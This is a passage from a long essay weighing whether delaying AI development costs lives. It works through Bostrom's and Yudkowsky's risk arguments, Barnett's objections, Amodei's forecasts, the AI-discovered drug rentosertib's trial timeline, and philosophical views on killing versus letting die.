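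By 2001 Yudkowsky regarded AI as an existential risk too, but still argued against slowing it down. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he reasoned that growing computing power would make AI easier to build but no easier to build safely, so waiting would let less capable people build it. Outlawing the research would put rogue states and fringe groups in the lead, much as More had argued. He also warned against avoiding one danger by accepting a bigger one. If a plan to avoid all existential risk has a 5 percent chance of working, and otherwise leads to a 90 percent risk of extinction, the total risk is 85.5 percent, so accepting a 20 percent risk is much better. The reasoning is correct, but Yudkowsky had no evidence that slowing AI down resembled the plan with a 5 percent chance of working.

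Yudkowsky's case for speed also relied on safety taking little extra work. He expected an AI project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on everything else. Eugene Leitl doubted that friendliness would help at all. In *Keeping AI at bay* (2001), he wrote that he did not care what goals AIs had if they were powerful, grew exponentially and had their own agendas.

Yudkowsky changed his mind in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described realizing that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have killed everyone, if they had worked at all. He concluded that he should have refused to proceed "until I know positively that the ground is safe". Other researchers told him that if careful people stopped to work on safety, careless ones would win the race. He had once made the same argument, but now thought these researchers could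 imagine losing to a rival more easily than making a fatal mistake themselves. Carl Shulman commented on the essay that the argument about rivals is not wrong in itself, but that people err when they apply it in a biased way.

This change came from a lower estimate of p, the chance that the technology works, and from a different view of failure. He could make it without caring less about the 150,000 deaths a day. When a heart drug fails in trials, the patients are roughly where they were before. If a superintelligence fails by killing everyone, the patients die too, so hurrying to build it saves none of them.

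He still felt short of time. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, wrote that every increase in computing power reduced the skill needed to wipe out humanity without making it easier to build friendly AI. He had wanted the Singularity Institute to create a superintelligence, but *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from machines that repeatedly improve themselves. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of the renamed institute, called for a global ban on developing superintelligence, although a quarter of a century earlier Yudkowsky had been ready to leave the country to escape much milder laws.

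### The people who die meanwhile

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection about forgone cures on the book's website, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*. They accept that a superintelligence could cure ageing far sooner, and that delay would therefore mean more deaths "if it weren't for the fact that superintelligence kills exactly the same people". They think it would be a tragedy if humanity never built one. They argue that, in the meantime, sick people have a better chance with ordinary biomedical research, AI systems built for narrow medical tasks, and preserving their brains until medicine can revive them.

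Whether this is true depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose a superintelligence built now would cure a dying patient unless it killed everybody. If the chance of catastrophe is 90 percent, the alternatives need to offer the patient more than a 10 percent chance of survival, and if it is 20 percent, they need to offer more than 80 percent. Nobody has revived a preserved brain, so the alternatives might beat 10 percent but surely not 80. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, found so much disagreement among experts that it could not comfortably judge whether everyone would die.

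Their other reply is that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure, or asked the families whether they accept the danger. This objection holds even if the risk is only 20 percent. But the same objection about consent applies to delay, since nobody has asked the dying whether they agree to wait.

### Bostrom's calculation

Nick Bostrom also came to put safety before speed, but his argument did not require AI to be especially dangerous. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like an overwhelming case for haste. Stars are giving off unused energy that an advanced civilization could use to support people, and the longer humanity delays spreading into space, the more people who could have lived there never exist.

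Bostrom estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

1. The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars.
2. Computers built around a star could perform about 10^42 operations per second.
3. A human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer, so each star could support 10^25 simulated minds, and all the stars together 10^38.
4. If a life lasts about a century, a century's delay loses 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 per second.

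Bostrom gave a second estimate for readers who doubt that a simulated mind counts as a person. If an average star could support 10 billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them, and each second of delay would lose more than 10^13 potential lives. By comparison, Yudkowsky's figure of 150,000 deaths a day is fewer than two per second.

Bostrom concluded that avoiding extinction matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to show that speed matters most. He reasoned that a delay loses only the first part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Stars like the Sun burn for about ten billion years, smaller ones burn for much longer, and galaxies last for billions of years. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades.

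To compare the two losses, let T be the number of years for which the resources remain usable, P the chance that humanity survives to use them, r the amount by which caution raises that chance, and d the delay in years. If every year of use is equally valuable, the expected value of the future is T × P without the delay and (T − d) × (P + r) with it. They are equal when

d = T × r ÷ (P + r)

If T is one billion years and caution raises the chance of survival from 99 to 100 percent, d is 1 billion × 0.01 ÷ 1, or 10 million years. If caution raises the chance from 50 to 51 percent, d is nearly 20 million years. The resources should also last for more than a billion years, so Bostrom's claim that one percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years" is conservative. By the same formula, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by one in 100 million.

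Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, should simply minimize existential risk. He assumed that future lives would be worth living and that a life does not count for less because many others exist. He thought the loss from delay would still be enormous even if people discounted future benefits somewhat. His estimate that avoiding one percentage point of risk justifies a delay of 10 million years is much more sensitive to discounting. At 1 percent a year, the entire future is worth only about as much as a hundred undiscounted years, so avoiding one percentage point of risk justifies a delay of about one year.

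### When only particular people count

On a person-affecting view, the 10^29 potential lives do not count. Bostrom reasoned that if nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from space, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives. He considered this a very large disaster but comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk would then be one important cause among several.

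But some people alive today might live that long, if a Singularity or a cure for ageing came in time. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1 percent, given how often technological forecasts have failed. A 1 percent chance of living for a billion years is worth an expected 10 million years if later years are as valuable as earlier ones. Bostrom was unsure whether they would be. He noted that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with much less money, but that advanced technology might provide better ways of turning resources into well-being.

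If the prize is that large, speed matters again. People have to avoid extinction, but they also have to stay alive until the technology arrives, and someone who dies of old age the year before loses as much as someone who dies in a catastrophe. Deaths of both kinds can therefore be counted equally. The table uses six billion people and 150,000 deaths a day, and assumes that the technology would prevent all of those deaths:

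| Cut in the risk of extinction | Longest worthwhile delay if all future lives count | Longest worthwhile delay if only living people count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 10 million years | about 1 year |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 years | 4 days |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 years | about 1 hour |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 years | about 6 minutes |

In 2003 Bostrom wrote only that someone with a person-affecting view would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. He did not calculate the right-hand column then, and he first published a detailed model of that balance in 2026.

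### Barnett's objection

In January 2026 Matthew Barnett, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize, published *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett 2026). He argued that nobody can predict how a policy will affect future people, though he did not deny that they matter. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, even with plenty of data. Nobody would accept a devastating war because of a calculation that it would bring great benefits over the next billion years. Barnett thought AI policy should likewise be judged by effects people can foresee, and he expected faster AI to bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of people now alive.

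This is a good reason to distrust a calculation that multiplies a guess by 10^23. But some distant effects are easier to predict than others. Charlie Guthmann replied that someone watching the first humans five million years ago could not have foreseen much about the fate of chimpanzees, but might have guessed that humans would dominate and chimpanzees would decline. The effects of extinction are even easier to predict, because an extinct species stays extinct, and housing policy has no comparable effect.

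Barnett answered that AI differs from an asteroid because AI systems that killed everybody would probably build a civilization of their own and might spread through space. He called this a "catastrophe of replacement", terrible for the eight billion people alive but not a loss of 10^23 future lives. He said that Bostrom's argument applied only to the destruction of all intelligent life, but Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers a permanent and drastic loss of potential. A future full of AIs would be such a loss if the AIs had no experiences, or had lives much less worth living than ours. Barnett thinks that sophisticated AIs would be conscious, and that people who doubt this give biology special importance without justification.

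Other readers questioned whether the AIs would replace humanity. Toby Tremlett pointed out that people might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI could maintain itself. If everyone died, the power stations would fail and the AIs would stop too, so the loss would be as final as one caused by the asteroid. Dylan Richardson thought artificial minds might be much stranger than Barnett assumed, perhaps with only brief episodes of experience, and might never build a civilization.

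David Denkenberger replied that a universe taken over by AIs would almost certainly differ in value from one under human control, and that with so much at stake, even a tiny difference would outweigh the present generation. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only postpone it, which would just give humans some extra time in control of the Earth. Denkenberger replied that this would be true only if human control were certain to end eventually. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that it lasted, multiplied by 10^23 lives, would give an expected 10^14 lives, more than 12,000 times the present population.

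Denkenberger's arithmetic is right, but nobody can estimate a chance of one in a billion here. Delay might also make lasting human control less likely by the same amount, for example by giving a worse developer time to take the lead. Barnett's point about unpredictability is strongest against probabilities this small, and much weaker if a delay would reduce the risk by several percentage points.

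The benefits Barnett expects are also uncertain. Guthmann wrote that one cannot claim ignorance about the harms and "then assume the benefits are guaranteed". He thought that even if AI could invent drugs instantly, approval would take at least seven years, so powerful AI in 2030 would have little effect on the drugs patients take until the early 2040s. Still, medicine in the 2040s is much easier to predict than the next billion years.

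Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by only one. Both judgements fit the right-hand column of the table. With eight billion people alive, a ten-point reduction would save 800 million lives in expectation, far more than die in a year. A one-point reduction would save 80 million, far fewer than the nearly one billion people he expects to die during a ten-year delay.

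Barnett doubts that a pause would make AI much safer. He argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and that AI models have improved in the same way. The commenter titotal agreed that people adapt to technology as it spreads, but asked why Barnett wanted to speed it up, since adapting is harder when change is fast. Barnett's argument also has the same problem as Kurzweil's example of computer viruses, because nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it.

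Vasco Grilo, who broadly agreed with Barnett, put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in 10 million. Removing all of that risk would justify a delay of about six minutes for the sake of people now alive, or a century on Bostrom's original reasoning.

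## Claims since 2023 that slowing AI costs lives

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The request was more specific than Joy's, which did not list the technologies to give up or say for how long. Josh Cason soon made the objection about forgone cures on Twitter, asking people to raise a hand if they or someone they loved had a terminal illness and could not wait for a "make believe moratorium".

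About 170,000 people die each day, or 31 million in six months. A six-month pause could have caused at most that many deaths, and would have reached that number only if AI were otherwise going to abolish death and the pause delayed this by the full six months.

### Two statements from 2023

The journalist Kelsey Piper answered Cason in a 2023 post, *The costs of caution*, and accepted most of the objection. She wrote that nearly all deaths are in some sense preventable with sufficiently advanced medicine, and that only tens of thousands of top researchers are working on the problem. Once AI could do their jobs, she argued, there might be hundreds of millions of artificial researchers, each much better than any human. A cure for cancer otherwise expected in 2200 might then arrive within years.

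Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought that speeding up advanced AI might be their best chance of living beyond the next few years. She still wanted to slow it down, because the risk of an irreversible catastrophe seemed too high. She mainly hoped that people would use the extra time to work out how to build such systems safely, as they must for a temporary delay to be worthwhile.

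In her example of cancer, slowing AI by one year would lead to one more year of cancer deaths. If AI brings the cure forward from 2200 to 2040, it prevents 160 years of these deaths, but a one-year slowdown would only move the cure to 2041. All 160 years of deaths would occur only if AI were banned permanently. A thousand times as many researchers also would not necessarily make research a thousand times as fast, since they would all have to wait for the same cell cultures to grow and the same patients to respond.

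Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on the firm's website on 16 October 2023. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and in the next sentence called deaths "preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing" a form of murder.

The first of those two sentences is about delaying AI, and the second is about preventing it from ever existing. Prevention can lead to far more deaths than delay, as the cancer example shows, but almost everyone Andreessen was arguing with wanted delay.

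Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) claims that AI could fix "scores of common causes of death", including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, but gives no number of deaths. Car crashes kill roughly 1.2 million people a year, about 2 percent of all deaths. Pandemics are irregular, and friendly fire is not a common cause of death even among soldiers. The manifesto's case therefore depends mostly on its general claim that human and machine intelligence together will transform medicine, for which it offers no evidence.

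The word "any" is also too strong, because a slowdown that prevented an accident or an attack would save lives. Fortune (2023) made this point the next day by asking about the lives that AI could "just as theoretically end".

### Amodei's compressed century

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that "powerful AI" would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, which he thought could come as early as 2026. He defined powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

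Amodei, who used to work in biology, reasoned that more than half of the field's progress comes from a few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR or the technique behind mRNA vaccines. He thought a lack of cleverness limited how often they were made. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and many could have been made earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. He therefore guessed that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He did not go as high as a hundred times because experiments take time and often depend on the results of earlier ones.

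This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is thin. A few people might also make several discoveries each because they have the best laboratories and the most money. CRISPR looks overdue in hindsight, now that people know which of the many curiosities found in bacteria were useful.

If Amodei's forecast is right, nearly all infectious disease would end, cancer would fall by 95 percent or more, and people would live to about 150. He said his list did not come from a rigorous method and would almost certainly be wrong in its details.

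Amodei did not use the forecast to argue against caution. He wrote that market forces would probably deliver the basic technology anyway, but that people's actions could greatly change the risks, which were the only obstacle to the good future he described. Others can still use his forecast to calculate deaths from delay. Suppose powerful AI makes medicine progress ten times as fast, and restraint delays it by a year. In that year, medicine makes one year of ordinary progress instead of ten, so it ends up nine years of ordinary progress behind where it would have been. At ten times the usual speed, that is a delay of nine tenths of a calendar year.

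If the new medicine would eventually prevent half of the world's 62 million deaths a year, the delay would lead to 62 million × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 28 million deaths. If the forecast has a 30 percent chance of being right, the expected number is about 8 million, several times the annual deaths from car crashes. That is about a thousandth of the world's population, so for people alive today the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points.

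### Barnett's billion

In an online discussion about delaying AI, Matthew Barnett wrote that setting major medical discoveries back by ten years could contribute to the early deaths of around a billion people alive today.

Barnett's figure of a billion deaths in ten years is too high. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die in a year and 620 million in ten years. That total includes deaths from all causes and assumes that the delayed discoveries would have prevented every one. A billion deaths in ten years would require an average of 100 million a year. The annual number is rising as the world's population ages, but not nearly fast enough to reach that average in the next decade. Some of those who die will also be children born during the decade, and Barnett's figure covers only people alive today.

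A more defensible figure is based on de Grey's estimate that ageing causes about two thirds of deaths, or 413 million over ten years. If there is an even chance that AI would have prevented them, the expected toll is about 207 million. Barnett's argument barely depends on the other 800 million, because 207 million deaths would already exceed the combined toll of the two world wars.

How much the delay would improve safety matters more. One of Barnett's critics thought that a well-timed slowdown of five years or less could cut the risk from AI by about half, while Barnett thought that even a long delay would reduce it only slightly. On the assumption most favourable to Barnett, AI would prevent every death, so a five-year delay would result in 310 million deaths. If the slowdown halved the risk, it would still save more people than it killed whenever the original risk of extinction was above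 about 8 percent. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the original risk would have to be above about 39 percent. So two people who agree about the value of cures can disagree about a pause because they expect different results from safety research.

### Rentosertib, from target to patient

All these totals depend on better AI soon reducing deaths. Rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best test so far of how quickly that happens. The disease scars the lungs until patients can no longer breathe, and half of them die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the disease but do not reverse it. In September 2026, rentosertib's developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced that the first patient had taken the pill in what the company called the first Phase 3 trial of a drug developed using generative AI.

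Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, describe how Insilico found the drug. One AI system combined data from patients' tissue with the scientific literature to rank the proteins that a drug might act on. A little-studied enzyme called TNIK ranked first in the class of proteins the researchers chose to search. A second system generated molecules to fit into the enzyme and block it, and chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The early versions worked on the enzyme but dissolved poorly, and the liver would have broken them down too quickly, so the chemists had to improve them. The whole process took about 18 months to produce a candidate for the safety studies that come before human trials.

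After that, a drug usually goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety, usually in healthy volunteers, Phase 2 tests for signs of benefit in a small group of patients, and Phase 3 tests whether the benefit holds in a larger group. The table's dates for rentosertib come mainly from Proffitt (2026), *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. The dates for the earlier trials come from Pulse 2.0's *Insilico Medicine Completes First Dose In Patients In Phase II Clinical Trial* and AJMC (2024), and the date for the candidate follows from the 18 months.

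| Step | Date | Months since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| AI system identifies the target | end of 2019 | |
| Insilico chooses a candidate molecule | about mid-2021 | 18 |
| Phase 1 results | early 2023 | about 20 |
| First Phase 2 patient | June 2023 | about 4 |
| Phase 2 results | November 2024 | 17 |
| First Phase 3 patient | September 2026 | 22 |
| Last Phase 3 patient joins | November 2028 (planned) | 26 |
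| Phase 3 results | December 2029 (planned) | 13 |
| Application for approval | March 2030 (planned) | 3 |
| Approval | September 2030 (hoped for) | 6 |

The time from target to approval would be ten years and nine months. AI mainly shortened the first 18 months. In its announcement of the trial in July, Insilico Medicine (2026) said early discovery usually takes two and a half to four years, so by the company's comparison AI saved between one year and two and a half. Even if AI had produced the molecule instantly, approval would only move from September 2030 to March 2029. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that once a company has its candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

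Drugs discovered by AI reach patients very slowly. Someone diagnosed on the day the first Phase 3 patient took the drug will, more likely than not, be dead by September 2030. The same is true of most of the terminally ill people on whose behalf Cason objected to a moratorium. A drug that AI discovers next year would not reach them in time if it took as long as rentosertib. Most of the people who would die because of a pause on AI research are still healthy, although their deaths count just as much.

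The number of lives saved by the faster discovery depends on whether the drug works. The Phase 2 trial had 71 patients in four groups, so fewer than 20 in each. After 12 weeks, patients taking 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but the trial was mainly designed to test safety, and nobody yet knows whether patients on the drug live longer. Side effects included diarrhoea, low potassium and liver damage, though *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes them as rare.

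A rough estimate can start from the American rate that Ren and colleagues cite, 6.8 new cases a year per 100,000 people, or about 23,000 in a population of 340 million. If rentosertib would save a quarter of these patients from dying of the disease, and has a 58 percent chance of passing Phase 3, about the average for all drugs, it would prevent an expected 3,300 deaths a year in a country the size of the United States. Having it one to two and a half years sooner would prevent an expected 3,300 to 8,300 deaths. Gieringer's estimates for a seven-month delay of a beta blocker were similar.

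AI could find many such drugs at once, as Amodei expects. Insilico alone has chosen 31 candidates, and regulators have cleared 13 of them for human trials. But Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that few AI drugs have reached human trials. Those that have did better than ordinary drugs in Phase 1, though the advantage may not last in later phases. Phase 1 mainly shows whether a drug is safe, and a safe drug may still not treat the disease. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial.

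### Whether AI can speed up the trials

Rentosertib came from AI systems of 2019 to 2021, so its history can't refute a forecast about far more capable systems. Amodei argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. COVID-19 vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he speculated that as AI designs better drugs, trials might take one year.

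Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for faster clinical trials, replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that Amodei had confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. She pointed out that only about 10 percent of the drugs that enter human trials are ever approved. AI may well raise this share. But however confident researchers are in a drug, they must still recruit patients, ship the drug to hospitals, satisfy regulators and wait for the results.

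Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of older women in particular. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone in much the same way, and tests on them predict so well which drugs will work that 84 percent of Phase 3 trials succeed. AI is supposed to make drug success roughly this predictable for every disease. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage trials. To prove that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, and few are willing to pay.

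Teslo is right that better drugs do not automatically bring faster trials, but she separates success and speed too sharply. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial will take 26 months to recruit 320 people. If the expected benefit were twice as large, 80 people might be enough to show it, and Insilico could recruit them in six and a half months at the same pace. Regulators might still want more patients, since a rare side effect is easy to miss among 80. Each patient would also take the drug for 52 weeks, so this trial could not fit into Amodei's single year, even with instant recruitment and an overnight review.

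A higher success rate would also save lives, even if drugs took as long to arrive as they do now. If half of the drugs entering trials won approval instead of a tenth, the same number of trials would produce five times as many treatments.

The disagreement matters most for ageing, because the largest estimates of deaths from delay all assume that AI will defeat it. Teslo calls ageing the most extreme case, since proving that a drug extends life would mean following large numbers of people for decades. Amodei saw the same problem and hoped for a reliable measure of ageing that changes quickly, so that researchers would not have to wait for people to die. Regulators already approve some drugs based on such substitutes, called surrogate endpoints. These save time and help attract investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study comparing blood cancers, where the FDA accepts surrogates in about 92 percent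 of approvals, with solid tumours, where it accepts them in about half. Private companies invested 112 percent more in blood cancers.

It took twelve years to qualify bone density as a surrogate for fractures, mainly because companies kept their trial data separate and nobody had much reason to pay for a measure that their competitors could also use. AI could have analysed the data faster, but somebody would still have had to persuade the companies to share it. Surrogates can also mislead. Encainide and flecainide steadied the heartbeat but killed patients. A drug that improved a measure of ageing while shortening life would be even harder to detect.

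Very little of rentosertib's schedule is biologically necessary. Patients took the drug for 12 weeks in Phase 2 and will take it for 52 in Phase 3, a total of about 15 months out of the 111 between the choice of the molecule and approval. Phase 1 and animal studies took up some of the rest. But 22 months passed between the Phase 2 results and the first Phase 3 patient, and recruitment is scheduled to take 26 months, with each of about 50 hospitals recruiting one patient every four months. Cutting recruitment to six months would bring approval forward by 20 months, about as much time as AI saved in finding the drug.

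Teslo notes that AI can help with this by matching patients to trials, choosing hospitals and drafting documents for regulators, but she expects only marginal gains unless the rules change too. She recommends the Australian system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and the researchers only have to notify the regulator. People in the industry say such trials start about twice as fast there as in the United States. Her proposal resembles Wardell's in the 1970s. It matters to the argument about AI because it could save some of the same patients without adding to the risk of extinction. It would also make AI's discoveries more valuable when they came, so supporters and opponents of a pause could both want it.

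### Slowing general models but not medicine

*Fortune* raised another objection to Andreessen, asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. If nobody is, governments could hold back general models such as GPT-4's successors and leave medical AI alone. Kurzweil had similarly proposed relinquishing only some nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky and Soares recommend narrow medical AI as an alternative to superintelligence.

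The development of rentosertib supports this objection. Insilico's software identified the drug's target at the end of 2019, more than three years before the open letter, and the company's two main AI systems were built for drug discovery. A six-month pause on models beyond GPT-4 would probably not have changed any date in the table. The driverless cars that might prevent the car crashes Andreessen cites also run on systems designed for driving.

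Amodei's forecast is different, because it depends on general models. He means a "virtual biologist" that does everything a human biologist does, including inventing methods, designing experiments and directing the robots or people who carry them out, rather than a tool for analysing data. He described AlphaFold, the Nobel-winning system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a narrow tool that only points the way. So exempting medical AI from a slowdown would avoid losing the few thousand lives that a drug like rentosertib might save, but not the millions in Amodei's forecast.

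The larger number depends on the same abilities that frighten the critics. A system that can order materials, direct a laboratory and work unsupervised for weeks, in millions of copies, is close to what the open letter wanted to postpone, so pausing that kind of AI would also delay the virtual biologist. Kurzweil's point that benefits and risks are entangled is stronger here than it was for nanotechnology, where a machine could be useful inside the body without being able to copy itself.

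The loss from a pause would be smaller than the whole benefit of general AI, because laboratories could keep the models they already have. Researchers could go on using them to read papers, write code and plan experiments, and would learn to use them better. The loss is the difference between those models and the ones that would have replaced them. In medicine, this difference could be modest for the first year or two, because a new drug spends most of its time in trials. It would grow with the length of the pause, especially if the next models would have been the first that could do a biologist's whole job.

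Medical AI also could not be fully separated from general AI, because it benefits from techniques that general AI made popular. Insilico's target-finding system, for example, included generative pretrained transformers, the type of network that OpenAI's GPT models are named after. A pause might slow the supply of such techniques, but it might also free chips and skilled people for medical work, and it is hard to tell which effect would be larger.

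Specialised models can also be dangerous. A model as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language might help to design vaccines, but it might also help somebody to engineer the plague that Joy feared. A government that paused general models but exempted everything medical would not reduce that danger. If it also restricted models that can design viruses, it would have to accept some delay to vaccines.

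## Whether preventing a cure is like killing

Andreessen called the many deaths he expected from delay a form of murder. The word implies that such a death is as bad as one in an accident, and that whoever causes the delay is as responsible as whoever causes the accident. People who make the argument often add that the deaths seem different only because of a bias. Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, a death in an earthquake can be as bad as one that a person caused, even though no one is to blame for the earthquake.

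Barnett defended the claim about badness in an online exchange in 2026. He wrote that if somebody blocked the development of a cure and he then died of cancer, they would have harmed him, whatever they chose to call it. His critic at first denied this, then agreed that anyone who dies suffers a harm, but still held the disease responsible rather than the people who had slowed the research. Responsibility seems the right thing to disagree about. A woman of fifty loses the same decades whether she is killed by a car or by a cancer that a delayed drug would have cured, but it is less clear that the people behind the delay did the same thing to her as the driver.

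### Doing harm and allowing it

The philosopher James Rachels argued in *Killing and Starving to Death* that letting someone die is just as bad as killing them, though most people think killing is worse. His best-known argument, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, compares two men. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels argued that if Jones is as bad as Smith, the difference between killing and letting die cannot matter in itself.

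Warren Quinn replied that killing and letting die differ in how much it takes to justify them. The police need less of a reason to enter a home without permission than a private citizen does, but a police break-in with no good reason is at least as bad as a burglar's. In the same way, letting someone die may be easier to justify than killing, although either is terrible without a justification. This fits the drug cases well, since a regulator who waits for a cancer study has a reason that might justify the delay, while the supervisor who would not sign for insulin because quick approval might look bad had a much poorer one.

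Rachels's view would also make Andreessen's charge apply to more people than he would want. If letting people die is as bad as killing them, every investor who buys shares instead of mosquito nets for people who need them is doing something as bad as killing, just like people who want to slow AI.

Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it. In her view, someone does harm by starting a harmful sequence of events or keeping it going, but only allows harm by removing an obstacle that would have stopped the sequence or by failing to stop it. Doing harm violates a right against interference, which she thought generally stronger than a right to help. On her account, a government that blocks a cure removes an obstacle to the disease, so it allows the deaths that follow.

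Removing something that would have saved a life sometimes seems like killing and sometimes like letting die. Suppose a man jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a net beneath him, but the man's enemy pulls it away. The enemy seems to have killed the man, even though he only removed an obstacle to his death. Now suppose a donor's accountant is about to send a tenth of the donor's income to save lives in a poor village, and the donor calls to cancel the payment. The donor also removes something that would have saved lives, but seems only to let the villagers die.

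Both cases come from McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993). On his account, withdrawing aid is letting die only if the person withdrawing it also provided it, and the aid either needs further effort from that person or has not yet begun to work. The donor meets both conditions, but the enemy fails the first because the firefighter provided the net.

Philosophers still disagree about such cases. None of the philosophers in the table was discussing a ban on research, so the last column applies their views to a new example.

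| Removing someone's safety net is | Defenders | A government ban on private research would be |
|---|---|---|
| always doing harm | Quinn, Jonathan Bennett | doing harm |
| always allowing harm | Foot, Samuel Rickless | allowing harm |
| sometimes one and sometimes the other | McMahan, Fiona Woollard | doing harm by McMahan's test, because the government did not provide the research |
| in a category of its own | Matthew Hanser, Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland | for Hanser, worse than allowing harm, because the laboratories do not belong to the government |

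Rickless thinks we misjudge the case because the enemy is malicious. He argues that if a passer-by moved the net to catch five other people, this would look much more like letting the first man die. That matters here because supporters of a pause are not trying to kill patients. But a passer-by who moved the net to clear the pavement would also seem to have done something much worse than failing to help, so malice cannot be the whole explanation.

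### The surgeon and the gunman

Barnett compared a government that forces AI companies to pause to someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. He distinguished this from a person who chooses not to advance medicine.

The critic answered that force was not what mattered. A surgeon who walks out mid-operation also harms the patient, and the patient can sue. A scientist forced to retire has a complaint, but the people the scientist's later discoveries would have helped cannot sue anyone. Barnett replied that legal liability had no bearing on his question, which was whether their deaths were a harm worth preventing.

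Barnett is right about the lawsuits, because courts refuse to hear many complaints that are morally sound. The critic is right that a surgeon can do wrong without using force, but this is because the surgeon has taken the patient on and cut the patient open. Where nobody has made such a commitment, force matters a great deal. A passer-by may be free not to attempt a dangerous rescue, but that doesn't entitle anyone to hold back a passer-by who is willing to try. *Killing versus letting die*, on the pro-migration website Open Borders, presents a similar argument about immigration laws, that forcibly preventing people from helping themselves is akin to murder.

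The analogy leaves out why the gunman intervened. Suppose the surgeon is using an anaesthetic that might explode and kill everyone in the hospital. Stopping the operation still prevents a rescue, but it may be justified, depending on how likely the explosion is. Barnett acknowledged that his case for faster AI depends largely on the risk being low. So the analogy cannot settle the argument about AI for anyone who thinks the risk is high.

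### Bans, grants and pauses

Declining to fund research is the clearest case of allowing harm. The funder takes nothing from the patients, and the same money may save people with a different disease. Cancelling a grant halfway through is more disruptive, but by McMahan's test it is still letting die, because the funder provided the aid and the research needs more of it. Someone who persuades a funder to refuse a grant it would otherwise have made is in a position more like that of the enemy with the firefighter's net. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay on doing and allowing, advises care in commenting on such applications.

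A company that slows its own work also allows harm, since it withholds only its own effort. The critic in the exchange with Barnett thought that patients have no right to the results of scientists' work unless the public has already paid for it. Another exception is a company that has promised a drug to the patients in its trial, and therefore owes it to them. A company that shelves a drug and uses its patent to keep rivals from making it is also an exception, because it prevents others from helping patients as well as withholding its own help.

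A government ban on research is harder to justify than a company's decision to slow its own work. Frances Kamm argues that letting someone die can be easier to justify than killing because the victim loses only life he would have had through the help of the person who lets him die. This excuses the company but not the government, because the patients would have had the researchers' help, not the government's. The usual reason for a ban is that the research itself endangers other people, which is at least the right kind of reason.

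### Cures that nobody has invented yet

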